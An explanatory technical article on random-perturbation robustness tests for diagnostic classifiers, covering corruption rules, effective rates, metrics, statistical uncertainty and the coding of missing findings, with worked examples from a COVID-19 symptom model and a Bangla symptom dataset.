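# Testing diagnostic classifiers with randomly missing and corrupted inputs

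## Diagnostic classifiers and the problem of incomplete input

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes a patient's findings and returns a diagnosis. A finding is a single piece of information about the patient, such as a symptom, a sign that a clinician observes, an item of medical history or a test result. Developers build these programs from past cases with known diagnoses. The simplest take a handful of yes-or-no symptoms and return one probability, while larger ones choose among dozens of diseases.

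Patients forget, misjudge or withhold symptoms, and clinicians do not ask every question or order every test. A classifier that performs well on complete, accurate case records may therefore perform worse in practice. Developers commonly estimate how much worse with a random-perturbation test, in which they delete or add findings at random at a set rate in the trained classifier's input and measure how far its performance falls. A smaller drop indicates a more robust classifier.

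### From findings to a diagnosis

The input to such a classifier is a profile: the full list of findings for one case, usually with a 1 for each finding that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time tracking of self-reported symptoms to predict potential COVID-19*, published a classifier small enough to work through by hand. They built it from the reports of smartphone-app users who had also had a laboratory test for the virus, and it uses four symptoms plus age and sex. Take a 40-year-old woman who has lost her sense of smell and taste, coughs persistently and is skipping meals, but has no severe fatigue. Her symptom profile is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the published weights give this sum:

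| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.32 |
| Age | 40 | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Loss of smell and taste | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Persistent cough | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Severe fatigue | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Skipped meals | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Total | | | 0.73 |

The method is logistic regression. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and turns the total x into a probability with the formula e^x / (1 + e^x). A total of 0.73 gives a probability of 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the prediction is COVID-19. A symptom coded as 0 adds nothing to the total. For many possible diseases, the usual extension uses a separate set of weights for each disease and picks the one with the highest total.

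Bernoulli naive Bayes works from frequencies. Training estimates how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs in it. For a new profile, the program multiplies these numbers together for every disease c and picks the highest score:

score(c) = P(c) × the product, over all findings j, of θ_cj if finding j is present, or 1 − θ_cj if it is absent

Here P(c) is the frequency of the disease and θ_cj is the share of its patients who have finding j. The method is "naive" because it treats findings as independent once the disease is fixed, although findings such as fever and chills are not. Suppose 80% of patients with disease A have a rash, against 10% of patients with disease B. A 1 for rash (present) multiplies A's score by 0.8 and B's by 0.1, while a 0 (absent) multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.9. The lack of a rash therefore counts as evidence against A. *Naive Bayes*, a page in the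 manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this property as specific to the Bernoulli version.

Boosted trees combine many small decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the findings (is there a fever? if so, is there a rash?) that ends in a score. Training adds one tree at a time, looking for the one that most improves on the existing trees, and the prediction comes from the sum of all the scores. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes this method for one popular program. Later questions in a tree depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the same finding can matter a lot in one profile and hardly at all in another.

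Profiles in research usually contain more than four symptoms. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation* (Nushra, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods, among others, on a public Bangla-language dataset with 172 symptoms, 85 diseases and 725 distinct profiles.

### Measures of performance

A classifier nearly always fits the cases it was built from better than it fits new ones. Researchers therefore divide their cases into a training set, from which they estimate the weights or frequencies, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. Menni and colleagues split their British cases 80 to 20. Nushra and colleagues trained on 609 profiles and tested on 116, and repeated this with ten random splits, because with so few cases the score from a single split can be too high or too low by chance. In a random-perturbation test, researchers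 add the errors to the test set after training is over.

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the classifier predicts the right disease. Top-k accuracy counts a case as correct if the right disease is among the classifier's k best guesses. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a conversational program for symptom assessment, used top-5 accuracy to compare the program with clinicians. If a missing symptom moves the right disease from first place to third, the case becomes an error under accuracy but stays correct under top-5 accuracy.

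Both measures can make a classifier look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the rest. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 10 have a disease, a program that returns "healthy" for everyone has an accuracy of 99%, but its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it identifies as having it, is zero. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a classifier identifies as not having it. Standard screening for trisomies (conditions in which a fetus has an extra chromosome) also has high accuracy but poor sensitivity. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* attributes this combination to the large majority of unaffected pregnancies in the study.

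The COVID-19 classifier had a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.78 on its British test set. When Menni and colleagues removed loss of smell and taste from the model, sensitivity dropped to 0.33 and specificity rose to 0.84. Without this information, the classifier missed more infected people but wrongly flagged slightly fewer uninfected people, and a single accuracy figure would have combined these two changes.

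With 85 diseases there are 85 sensitivities, and researchers want one number. Macro-F1 is the usual choice. For each disease it combines recall, which is another name for sensitivity, with precision, the share of the cases that the classifier assigned to the disease that really have it. The combination is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all diseases, so a disease with two cases counts as much as one with forty. One of Nushra and colleagues' boosted-tree models, trained only on the original profiles, had an accuracy of 77.4% and a macro-F1 of 67.6%, the kind of gap that appears when a classifier does worst on rare diseases.

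Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found two different formulas in use under the name macro-F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines them, and the results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 can also be unstable on small test sets. In the Bangla study, the 116 test profiles cover all 85 diseases, so at least 54 diseases have exactly one test profile each. Recall for each of those is either 0 or 1 on any single pass, so one flipped prediction can move the average noticeably.

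### Absent information and wrong information

A profile can have missing or wrong information. For example, a blood test result is missing if nobody ordered the test. Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Feature Acquisition with Incomplete Training Data* that medical records often hold only the tests ordered for that patient. Information can be wrong because a patient has lost some sense of smell without noticing and reports no loss. Menni and colleagues list both false positive and false negative reports among the limits of their data.

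A missing item leaves the classifier with less information, while a wrong item pushes it towards another answer. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which covers programs that combine chest X-rays, heart tracings and laboratory values, distinguishes missing sources, which contribute nothing to the prediction, from corrupted sources, which stay in the calculation and may distort it. Some tests use only wrong information. For *DynamicDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis from video, the researchers flipped a set fraction of patients' history answers, changing yes to no, and no or unknown to yes, and measured the change in the final diagnosis.

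A list of 0s and 1s has no code for a question that nobody asked, so an unasked question ends up as a 0, the same code as a firm "no" from the patient.

Statisticians also classify missing values by cause, following a scheme that Donald Rubin published in 1976. Here x stands for a patient's findings, y for the disease and m for the record of which values are missing.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance that they are missing does not depend on any patient data, or p(m | x, y) = p(m). *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a laboratory result that is missing because someone dropped the test tube. Every patient's tube was equally likely to be dropped, so the remaining results are a fair sample of the whole.

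Values are missing at random (MAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed data. The name misleads many people, since the gaps can be very uneven. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, simulated blood pressure records in which the reading was missing for 80% of young people without cardiovascular disease but only 10% of elderly people with it. The missing readings were lower on average than the recorded ones. But among people of the same age group and cardiovascular status, missing and recorded readings were similar, so an analyst who knows both can correct for the gaps.

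Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself or on other unobserved facts. Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example is body mass index (BMI) in routine records. A doctor who can see that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh the patient and record the result. An overweight patient is therefore more likely to have a recorded BMI than a thinner patient whose record is otherwise identical.

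Analysts cannot tell MAR from MNAR by inspecting the data, because the comparison would require the missing values. They have to argue for one or the other from what they know about how the records were produced. MCAR, by contrast, can be tested, and according to Cowley and colleagues it rarely holds in clinical research.

Random deletion of findings closely resembles MCAR because every finding that is present has the same chance of being deleted, whatever the patient's age, disease or other symptoms. The match is not exact because only a finding that is present can be deleted, so the chance of deletion depends partly on the finding's value.

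### What the test measures, and what it leaves to others

A random-perturbation test is meant to measure how much a classifier's performance depends on getting a complete and correct profile. The classifier and the true diagnoses stay fixed and only the findings change, so any fall in the score comes from the damage to the input. A researcher can also set separate rates for lost and false findings to see which a given classifier tolerates better. The result is an average over many random errors of a stated type and rate. The test does not show whether hospitals or patients produce errors of that type.

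An adversarial attack also alters the input of a finished classifier, but an opponent chooses the alterations to change the prediction. For the woman with the probability of 0.67, omitting her cough lowers the probability to 0.60 and omitting the skipped meals lowers it to 0.58, so the prediction is still COVID-19 in both cases. Omitting the loss of smell and taste lowers it to 0.27 and changes the prediction. Deleting one of her three symptoms at random therefore changes the prediction one time in three, but an opponent who knew the weights would delete the loss of smell and taste every time. A good result on a random-perturbation test is thus no evidence that a classifier is secure against tampering.

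Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, distinguish "input perturbations and alterations" from "adversarial attacks" by intent. They use the first term for errors that generally arise unintentionally while measuring or processing data, and the second for inputs that someone altered deliberately. They add that adversarial samples usually come from people developing or validating models and do not occur in real clinical settings.

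Their review is the best available summary of what researchers in this field mean by robustness. They searched three databases on 1 March 2023, added some records from other sources, and ended with 274 records, from which they identified eight concepts. Besides the two just named, these are missing data, label noise (wrong diagnoses in the training data), imbalanced data (too few cases of some classes), feature extraction and selection, model specification and learning, and external data and domain shift (use on new populations or in new care settings). Input perturbation was the most studied, with 142 of 526 entries (27%), and imbalanced data the least, with 15.

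Balendran and colleagues' count of 526 is of combinations of medical specialty, model type, data type and robustness concept, not papers, so one paper that tested two kinds of model against two kinds of disturbance could be counted several times. Their review also treats missing data and input perturbation as separate concepts. A test that randomly perturbs symptom profiles therefore falls under both, because false additions are input perturbation and deletions, if interpreted as gaps, are missing data.

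Images were the most common type of data in the review, with 167 of the 526 combinations, against 82 for clinical data, and its examples of input perturbation include rotated, blurred and compressed pictures. The 27% therefore does not refer mainly to symptom lists. The authors searched mostly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so they may have missed work that used "stability" or "reliability" instead.

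## Corruption rules, rates and repeated draws

A random-perturbation test needs a rule for damaging a correct profile. Researchers use several rules, which can do very different amounts of damage at the same stated rate. A result such as "accuracy fell by 10 points at 5% noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

### Rules for yes-no findings

Write x_j for the original entry for finding j (1 if present, 0 if absent) and z_j for the entry after corruption. Independent deletion turns each 1 into a 0 with probability d, the deletion rate, and leaves every 0 alone. Independent false addition turns each 0 into a 1 with probability a, the false-addition rate, and leaves every 1 alone:

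deletion: P(z_j = 0 | x_j = 1) = d

false addition: P(z_j = 1 | x_j = 0) = a

"Independent" means the program makes a separate random choice for each entry, so losing the fever entry does not make losing the chills entry more likely. Copying the pattern of gaps from a real record would keep such links between missing entries.

A single formula covers both rules. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, used it in work on proving that a limited number of changes cannot alter a prediction:

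P(z_j ≠ x_j) = d^(x_j) × a^(1 − x_j)

The formula reduces to d for a present finding and to a for an absent one. Symmetric toggling is the special case in which d and a are equal, so present and absent findings are equally likely to flip.

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, call deletion "dropout" and toggling "bit-swap noise", and let each input have its own rate. If a researcher knows that patients forget to mention night sweats more often than chest pain, night sweats can have the higher deletion rate. They also describe a variant called blankout, which divides each surviving value by 1 − d so that the average input stays the same. Blankout is useful for training some models, but at a 10% rate it turns a 1 into 1.11, which means nothing for a symptom that is either present or absent. Plain deletion suits symptom profiles better, although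 the average profile gets shorter as the rate rises.

The program can also make a fixed number of changes per case. To delete m findings, it picks m of the k present findings at random, so each has an m/k chance of being deleted. Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from the experts*, removed or added between one and five findings per case when they tested diagnostic programs on simulated patients. A patient with five findings who loses three has lost 60% of them, and a patient with twelve has lost 25%, whereas under independent deletion both lose the same share on average.

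### Rules for measured values

Blood tests and other measurements need different rules because they are numbers on a scale. Under replacement, the program swaps some recorded values for random draws from the same measurement's distribution. *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers* (Chuah, Kruger and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to blood concentrations of metabolites, the products of cell metabolism. For each metabolite, the program computes the mean and standard deviation over all patients, discards a share r of the values at random, and fills each gap with a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

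Replacement also works for yes-no findings if the new entries come from the observed 1s and 0s instead of a normal curve. If a share f_j of patients have finding j, a present finding disappears with probability r(1 − f_j) and an absent one appears with probability r × f_j. For a rare finding, most replacements put a 0 where there was already a 0. On average, replacement leaves a finding as common as before, whereas deletion makes it rarer and symmetric toggling makes a rare finding more common.

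Gaussian noise keeps the original value and adds a random error to it:

z_j = x_j + e, where e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s × σ_j

Here σ_j is the spread of the measurement across patients and s controls the severity. Chuah and colleagues raised s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and replaced any negative result with zero, since a concentration cannot be negative.

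Their replacement share r also runs from 0 to 1, but the two scales are not equivalent. They can be compared by the correlation between original and corrupted values, which is 1 − r under replacement and 1/√(1 + s²) under Gaussian noise (ignoring the correction of negative values). Replacing half the values lowers the correlation to 0.5, while Gaussian noise at s = 1 lowers it only to 0.71. To lower it to 0.5, s would have to be about 1.7.

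### What a stated rate does to a profile

The nominal rate is the number that the researcher sets. The effective rate is the amount of change that a profile undergoes, and it depends on how many findings the patient has. For a profile with n possible findings, k of them present:

expected number of changes = k × d + (n − k) × a

Symptom profiles are mostly zeros, so n − k is usually much larger than k. For the Bangla dataset, Nushra and colleagues made artificial training profiles by corrupting real ones with d = 0.10 and a = 0.005, and the copies differed from their originals by 1.35 entries on average. Solving the formula for k gives about five symptoms per profile, out of 172 possible.

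The table shows how a rate of "5%" changes a profile with 5 of 172 findings present. The replacement row assumes that all findings are equally common.

| Rule at a nominal 5% | True findings lost | False findings added |
|---|---|---|
| Independent deletion | 0.25 | 0 |
| Independent false addition | 0 | 8.35 |
| Symmetric toggling | 0.25 | 8.35 |
| Replacement from each finding's distribution | 0.24 | 0.24 |
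| Deletion of three findings in 5% of cases | 0.15 | 0 |

Symmetric toggling at 5% leaves an average of 4.75 true findings and adds an average of 8.35 false ones. It is therefore almost entirely a test of false additions, and describing it as "5% missing or wrong data" would mislead most readers.

Bojchevski and colleagues had the same problem with network data, where a 1 stands for a link between two nodes. Toggling each entry with a probability of 1% in a network of 2,810 nodes would add about 79,000 random links, or 28 per node, when the average node has 6. They therefore set a much lower probability for adding a link than for deleting one.

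A graph of the results can mislead even when deletion and false addition have separate rates. Nushra and colleagues took deletion up to 70% and false addition up to 2%. For a profile with five symptoms, 70% deletion removes 3.5 findings on average and 2% false addition inserts 3.3, so the two curves end at about the same number of changes despite the very different rates.

In the study by Ravuri and colleagues, by contrast, "10% noise" means that 10% of the cases are corrupted, each with one to five changes, while the other 90% are intact. The five numbers of changes were equally common, so a corrupted case has three changes on average, and even the 50% setting averages only 1.5 changes per case over the whole test set. Under this design, accuracy should fall in a straight line as the percentage of corrupted cases rises. For example, a program that scores 90% on intact cases and 70% on corrupted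 ones should score 88% at the 10% setting and 80% at the 50% setting. The line therefore does not show how accuracy changes as individual profiles get worse.

Averages also conceal how unevenly the damage falls. At a deletion rate of 10%, a profile with five findings has a 0.9^5 = 59% chance of coming through untouched. If a test keeps each finding with probability 0.3, the number left is distributed as follows:

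| Findings left out of 5 | Share of profiles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 or more | 16% |

About 17% of the profiles are empty (0.7^5 = 0.168). A classifier that uses only symptoms must give every empty profile the same diagnosis, so it is right only for patients with that disease. The chance of an empty profile is 49% for a patient who started with two findings and 3% for one who started with ten. A low score at this setting may therefore be due mainly to empty profiles.

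A researcher can keep the empty profiles, count them separately, or redraw until at least one finding survives. Redrawing raises the average share of surviving findings from 30% to 36%.

### Running the test

The procedure is the same for all the rules:

1. Train the classifiers and freeze them. No weight, threshold or setting changes after this point.
2. Run them on the intact test set and save the prediction for every patient.
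3. Choose a rule and a rate.
4. Generate a random number between 0 and 1 for every entry of every test profile. Under deletion at rate d, change a 1 to a 0 if its number is below d.
5. Give the same corrupted profiles to every classifier, save the predictions, and score them against the true diagnoses.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new random numbers, M times in all, and average the M scores.
7. Go back to step 3 with the next rate. The averages plotted against the rate form the robustness curve.

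A corruption draw is one pass through steps 4 and 5. All classifiers should get the same draws because some draws are harder than others. For example, one draw might delete the most informative symptom from ten patients. With separate draws, a classifier could score higher only because its draws were easier.

A test can also reuse the same random numbers at every rate. A finding with the number 0.07 then disappears at 10% and stays missing at 20% and 30%, so each patient's profile only loses findings as the rate rises. This removes some of the random variation between neighbouring points on the curve.

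Saving the predictions for each patient along with the M scores takes almost no extra time or storage. Without the predictions, most of the uncertainty in the result cannot be calculated.

### Uncertainty from draws and from patients

If a researcher repeats the test with new random numbers, the score changes a little. It would also change with a different group of patients. More draws reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the random numbers.

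Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two. He wrote it for language models that answer each test question several times, but it carries over directly, with patients in place of questions and corruption draws in place of repeated answers. Let p_i be the long-run share of draws in which the classifier gets patient i right. For N patients and M draws:

variance of the mean accuracy = [variance of p_i across patients + (average of p_i × (1 − p_i)) / M] / N

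Only the second term shrinks as M grows. In Miller's worked example, the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance across patients is 1/12 and the average of p_i × (1 − p_i) is 1/6. Compared with one draw, two draws cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of draws can cut it by more than two thirds. With 116 patients, the size of the Bangla test set, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points after one draw and 2.7 after either fifty or a million.

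The patient part can be larger than in this example. It is largest when corruption affects patients in an all-or-nothing way, so that the classifier gets each one right either in every draw or in none. The variance across patients is then A(1 − A), where A is the mean accuracy. At 41% accuracy, roughly what the Bangla study's naive Bayes classifier reached at the harshest deletion setting, the calculation is:

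1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 116) = 0.09

The 95% margin can therefore reach about 9 points either way, from 32% to 50%, however many draws go into the average.

The shaded bands on published curves may not show the full uncertainty. In the Bangla study, they show the range that contains 95% of the results from 50 draws, all on the same 116 patients, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing only those patients. At a corruption rate of zero, the band has no width because every draw is identical. With intact inputs, however, the naive Bayes classifier got 113 of the 116 patients right, and Nushra and colleagues give a 95% interval of 92.7% to 99.1% for that score. They used the Wilson method, which works better near 100% than the simpler formula above; that formula would put the upper limit at 100.3%.

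Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the same omission in tests of language models, where researchers rerun a model on a fixed set of questions and report only the spread between runs. He calls the missing variation data noise. It cannot be observed by rerunning the same questions, but it can be estimated from how much the results differ between questions.

In a corruption test, each patient's results are first averaged over the M draws. The standard error is the standard deviation of these N averages divided by √N, and it includes both parts of the uncertainty. Treating 116 patients with 50 draws each as 5,800 separate cases would wrongly shrink the 9-point margin to 1.3 points. Miller warns against this kind of pooling because several results from one question are not independent.

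#### Choosing the number of draws

Chuah and colleagues used 1,000 corruptions at each noise level and Nushra and colleagues used 50. The number needed depends on the acceptable Monte Carlo standard error, the uncertainty from using a limited number of random draws. For the mean score, this error equals the standard deviation of the scores across draws divided by the square root of the number of draws. In Miller's evenly spread example with 116 patients, that standard deviation is 3.8 points, so 50 draws give an error of 0.54 points. Reducing the error to 0.1 points would take more than 1,400 draws, which would waste computing time when the error from the limited number of patients is 2.7 points.

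Statisticians who run simulations also have to choose a number of repetitions, and they seldom explain their choice. A review in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* found 87 studies that reported the number, and four of them justified it. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* recommends choosing the precision first and then calculating how many repetitions it requires, with a small pilot run if the variability is unknown. It also suggests that when the Monte Carlo errors are tiny, researchers can report only the largest instead of one for every result.

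#### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers score 41% and 35% on the same 116 corrupted profiles. Profiles that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other, so Miller recommends subtracting the two results patient by patient and computing the standard error from these differences. If the patient-level results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 9 points. It can be as large as 12.5 points if the researcher treats the scores as coming from separate groups of patients. Even the 9-point margin is too wide to say which classifier is better, but several hundred more patients might narrow it enough.

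Using the same draws for both classifiers makes their comparison more precise still. Two language models in Miller's setting vary independently when they answer a question again, but classifiers that share draws lose the same symptom in the same draw, so part of the variation between draws also cancels in the difference between their scores.

#### Variation between training runs

All of this applies to one finished classifier. A claim about a method, such as "naive Bayes tolerates missing symptoms better than boosted trees", is also uncertain because training on other cases would have produced a different classifier. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) divides the variance of a test score into noise from the finite test set and training instability, the variation in true performance across training sets and random starting points. A test on a single split cannot measure training instability.

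Nushra and colleagues ran their main comparison on ten splits but their corruption tests on only one. They caution that the ten splits share patients, so the spread in results across them does not measure how results would vary across independent groups of patients.

### Corrupting the test data or retraining

The procedure above adds errors after training. Some researchers instead corrupt the whole dataset before training. Chuah and colleagues, for example, trained a new classifier on each corrupted version of their data and tested it on patients whose values were corrupted in the same way.

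Corrupting only the test data can give very different results from retraining on data with the same damage. Suppose fever and chills nearly always occur together and a classifier has learned to rely on fever. If fever is removed only from the test profiles, the classifier may do badly. If fever is removed from the training data too, a new classifier will learn to use chills and may do almost as well as the original did before the damage. Corrupting only the test data therefore measures how well a trained classifier handles errors it did not meet in training, while retraining measures how much useful information a classifier can still learn from the damaged data.

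Researchers have argued about this choice most in work on explaining neural networks. To check whether an explanation method has found the inputs that matter most to a network, they remove the inputs it selected and measure how far accuracy falls. The older practice, described in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), altered only the test data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) objected that accuracy may fall either because the removal destroyed information or because the altered inputs looked unlike anything in training. It proposed removing the inputs from the training data as well and retraining the network.

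According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), a retrained model can draw on information in the remaining inputs that the original model never used, either because those inputs duplicated others or because the original model had not learned them well. A small drop in performance after retraining therefore does not show that the original model made little use of the removed inputs.

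Mixing the two causes is less of a problem for a diagnostic classifier that is already in use. If a clinic starts recording fewer symptoms, the classifier will receive profiles that are both less informative and unlike its training data, and the clinic will want to know the combined effect. Retraining is the better design for a developer who expects incomplete records and can prepare for them.

A developer can prepare a classifier for corrupted inputs by corrupting its training data. van der Maaten and colleagues tried this with images of handwritten digits, setting random pixels to zero in the test images. When half the pixels were gone, classifiers trained with random deletion did 40% to 60% better than those trained without it, depending on the training objective. For each deletion level, they chose the training settings using validation images with the same share of missing pixels as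 the test images. This tuned the classifiers to the exact amount of damage they would meet, which a hospital rarely knows in advance.

Reports of robustness tests should therefore state what corruption, if any, the classifiers' training data contained. The classifiers in the Bangla corruption tests were trained on artificially corrupted profiles, while Ravuri and colleagues tested one network trained this way and one that was not.

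### When corruption makes the diagnosis wrong

Scoring compares each prediction with the patient's original diagnosis, which assumes that the diagnosis is still correct for the corrupted profile. Van der Maaten and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption about documents, that deleting a few words rarely changes the topic.

Adding a symptom can change a diagnosis. Ravuri and colleagues give the example of a patient with a sore throat and a runny nose whose diagnosis is a common cold. If "cannot breathe" is added at random, the likely diagnosis becomes a severe throat infection. A program that switches to the infection has responded sensibly, but the test counts its answer as an error. When they tried random additions, they saw a huge drop in performance for every method, including the expert system whose rules had generated the cases. They left these results out because they could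 not tell bad predictions from labels that were no longer correct. In their main test they added only findings that are common in general, which are less likely to point to a different disease.

Whether the label is wrong depends on what the corruption represents. If it represents a recording error, the patient still has a cold but somebody ticked the wrong box, so "severe throat infection" is a misdiagnosis. If it represents a different patient who really cannot breathe, the label "cold" is wrong and the case should not count against the classifier. A test can use either interpretation, but even a perfect reasoner would lose points under the recording-error interpretation, which matters when comparing classifiers.

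Deleting a symptom leaves the diagnosis true, since a patient who forgets to mention a symptom still has the disease, but it can make the diagnosis impossible to determine. Suppose disease A causes fever, cough and a rash, and disease B causes fever, cough and joint pain. If the rash and joint pain are deleted, the two profiles are identical and no classifier can get both right. Even before any corruption, the Bangla data contain two identical profiles with different diagnoses. As the deletion rate rises, more profiles become identical and the best possible accuracy falls, so part of any drop in a classifier's accuracy is due to lost information.

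Adding findings independently can also produce impossible patients. In the knowledge base that Ravuri and colleagues used, a systolic blood pressure below 90 and one between 90 and 110 are separate findings, and a rule that treats each entry independently can turn on both. Their case simulator prevents such contradictions when it generates a patient. For example, it does not let a woman be both pregnant and not pregnant. A corruption rule needs a similar check to keep the corrupted profiles plausible.

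### Choosing what to measure

Accuracy is the most common outcome in these tests, but a change in accuracy reflects only the net change in the number of correct predictions. For example, a classifier might get 110 of 116 intact cases right. After corruption, 20 correct predictions become wrong, 2 wrong ones become correct, and 3 change from one wrong disease to another. Accuracy falls from 94.8% to 79.3%, a drop of 15.5 points. The changed-prediction rate, the share of patients whose prediction differs from the one for their intact profile, is 25 out of 116, or 21.6%.

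The changed-prediction rate does not require a known diagnosis, so a hospital can compute it on its own unlabelled records. It measures only how stable the output is, so a program that returns "common cold" for everybody gets a perfect rate of zero. A changed prediction is also not always a mistake, as the example of the patient who cannot breathe shows.

Sensitivity for each disease can reveal harm that overall accuracy hides. Suppose a test set has 90 patients with a common disease and 10 with a rare one. If correct predictions fall from 87 to 86 for the common disease and from 8 to 3 for the rare one, accuracy drops only 6 points, from 95% to 89%, but sensitivity for the rare disease drops from 80% to 30%. Most diseases in the Bangla test set have only one test profile. Averaging over 50 draws may give such a disease a sensitivity of 62%, which looks precise but still describes one patient.

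A test of a classifier that decides between disease and no disease should report specificity as well as sensitivity. All four symptoms in the COVID-19 classifier have positive weights, so deleting symptoms tends to lower sensitivity and raise specificity, while falsely adding them does the opposite. In a group where few people are infected, deleting symptoms could improve accuracy.

A classifier is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% have the disease. Corruption can spoil calibration without changing any prediction, which matters wherever a clinician uses the probability to decide on further tests. Suppose the COVID-19 classifier is well calibrated and about 67 of 100 women like the 40-year-old in the earlier example are infected. If their forms omit the cough, the classifier still predicts COVID-19 for all of them, but it gives each a probability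 of only 60%, which is too low.

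## When a missing finding is recorded as absent

A 0 in a profile can mean that a finding was checked and absent, or that nobody checked for it. A deletion test that changes a 1 to a 0 is usually meant to simulate an unchecked finding, but it uses the same code as a confirmed absence. Accuracy then falls partly because the classifier loses evidence for the right disease and partly because it receives false evidence against it.

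Health records contain the same ambiguity. In *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 0 for diabetes, where the patient may never have been diagnosed, or a doctor may have made the diagnosis without entering or sharing it. They call a missing value a "known unknown" if the record marks it as missing and an "unknown unknown" if it looks like an ordinary 0. In yes-no data, recording a present finding as 0 in this way is usually called underreporting.

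### The cost of the wrong code in naive Bayes

Take two diseases, a and b, and let θa and θb be the shares of their patients who have a certain finding. Naive Bayes multiplies one factor per finding into each disease's score. Dividing the score for a by the score for b and taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log(score(a) / score(b)) = log(P(a) / P(b)) + the contributions of all findings

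A positive total favours a. The contribution of each finding depends on its status:

- present: log(θa / θb)
- absent: log((1 − θa) / (1 − θb))
- unknown: 0

The value for an unknown finding comes from adding the probabilities of the two possibilities. A patient with disease a has the finding with probability θa and lacks it with probability 1 − θa, and these probabilities sum to 1. The same is true for disease b, so the ratio of the two sums is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In practice, the program leaves the finding out of the product.

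With θa = 0.9 and θb = 0.1, the finding contributes +2.2 to the total if recorded as present, −2.2 if absent and 0 if unknown. Suppose a patient with disease a has the finding, but it is missing from the profile. Marking it as unknown lowers the total by 2.2, while coding it as absent lowers the total by twice as much, 4.4. If everything else in the profile adds up to +1 and a and b are the only candidates, the probability of a is 96% with the finding recorded as present, 73% as unknown and 23% as absent.

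The factor of two comes from the symmetry of 0.9 and 0.1. Other frequencies give very different results:

| θa | θb | Present | Absent | Loss if unknown | Loss if coded absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +2.2 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | +3.4 | −0.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.7 | −3.9 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The second row describes a finding that is uncommon in disease a but very rare in disease b. Most patients with disease a don't have it anyway, so a false 0 does little extra harm. The third row describes a finding that nearly every patient with disease a has, such as fever in an acute infection. Its presence is weak evidence for a, but its absence almost rules a out, so a false 0 does nearly seven times as much harm as leaving the value missing.

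The multinomial version of naive Bayes ignores findings that do not occur, according to the scikit-learn documentation. A finding wrongly recorded as absent therefore doesn't count against the right disease, but the classifier also can't use correctly recorded absences as evidence against the wrong ones.

### Ways to encode a gap

In the COVID-19 classifier, the constant of −1.32 is the starting total for somebody with none of the symptoms. Recording an unknown symptom as 0 adds nothing to the total, so the person gets the same score as if the symptom were absent. An unknown symptom should add an amount between 0 and its full weight.

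Suppose that the 40-year-old woman in the earlier example gave no answer about smell and taste, and that 40% of people with her age, sex and other answers have lost these senses. The correct probability is then the average of the results for "yes" and "no", weighted 40 to 60, which is 43%. The classifier's output depends on what the program puts in the gap:

| Entry for loss of smell and taste | Total | Probability of COVID-19 |
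|---|---|---|
| 1 (her true answer) | 0.73 | 67% |
| 0 | −1.02 | 27% |
| 0.4 | −0.32 | 42% |
| −1 | −2.77 | 6% |

The last row covers −1 because, as Han and colleagues note, it is a common code for missing values in yes-no data. The code works only in a program that treats it as missing. Logistic regression multiplies −1 by the weight like any other number, so a missing value counts as stronger evidence against COVID-19 than a "no".

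#### An explicit missing value

Many programs accept a special entry called NaN ("not a number") for a missing value. In boosted trees, a profile with a gap must still take one of two branches at each question about the missing value. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that XGBoost learns which branch to use during training. If every training profile is complete, no data informs that choice, so a NaN in the test set follows the software's default branch and the test partly measures the effect of that default.

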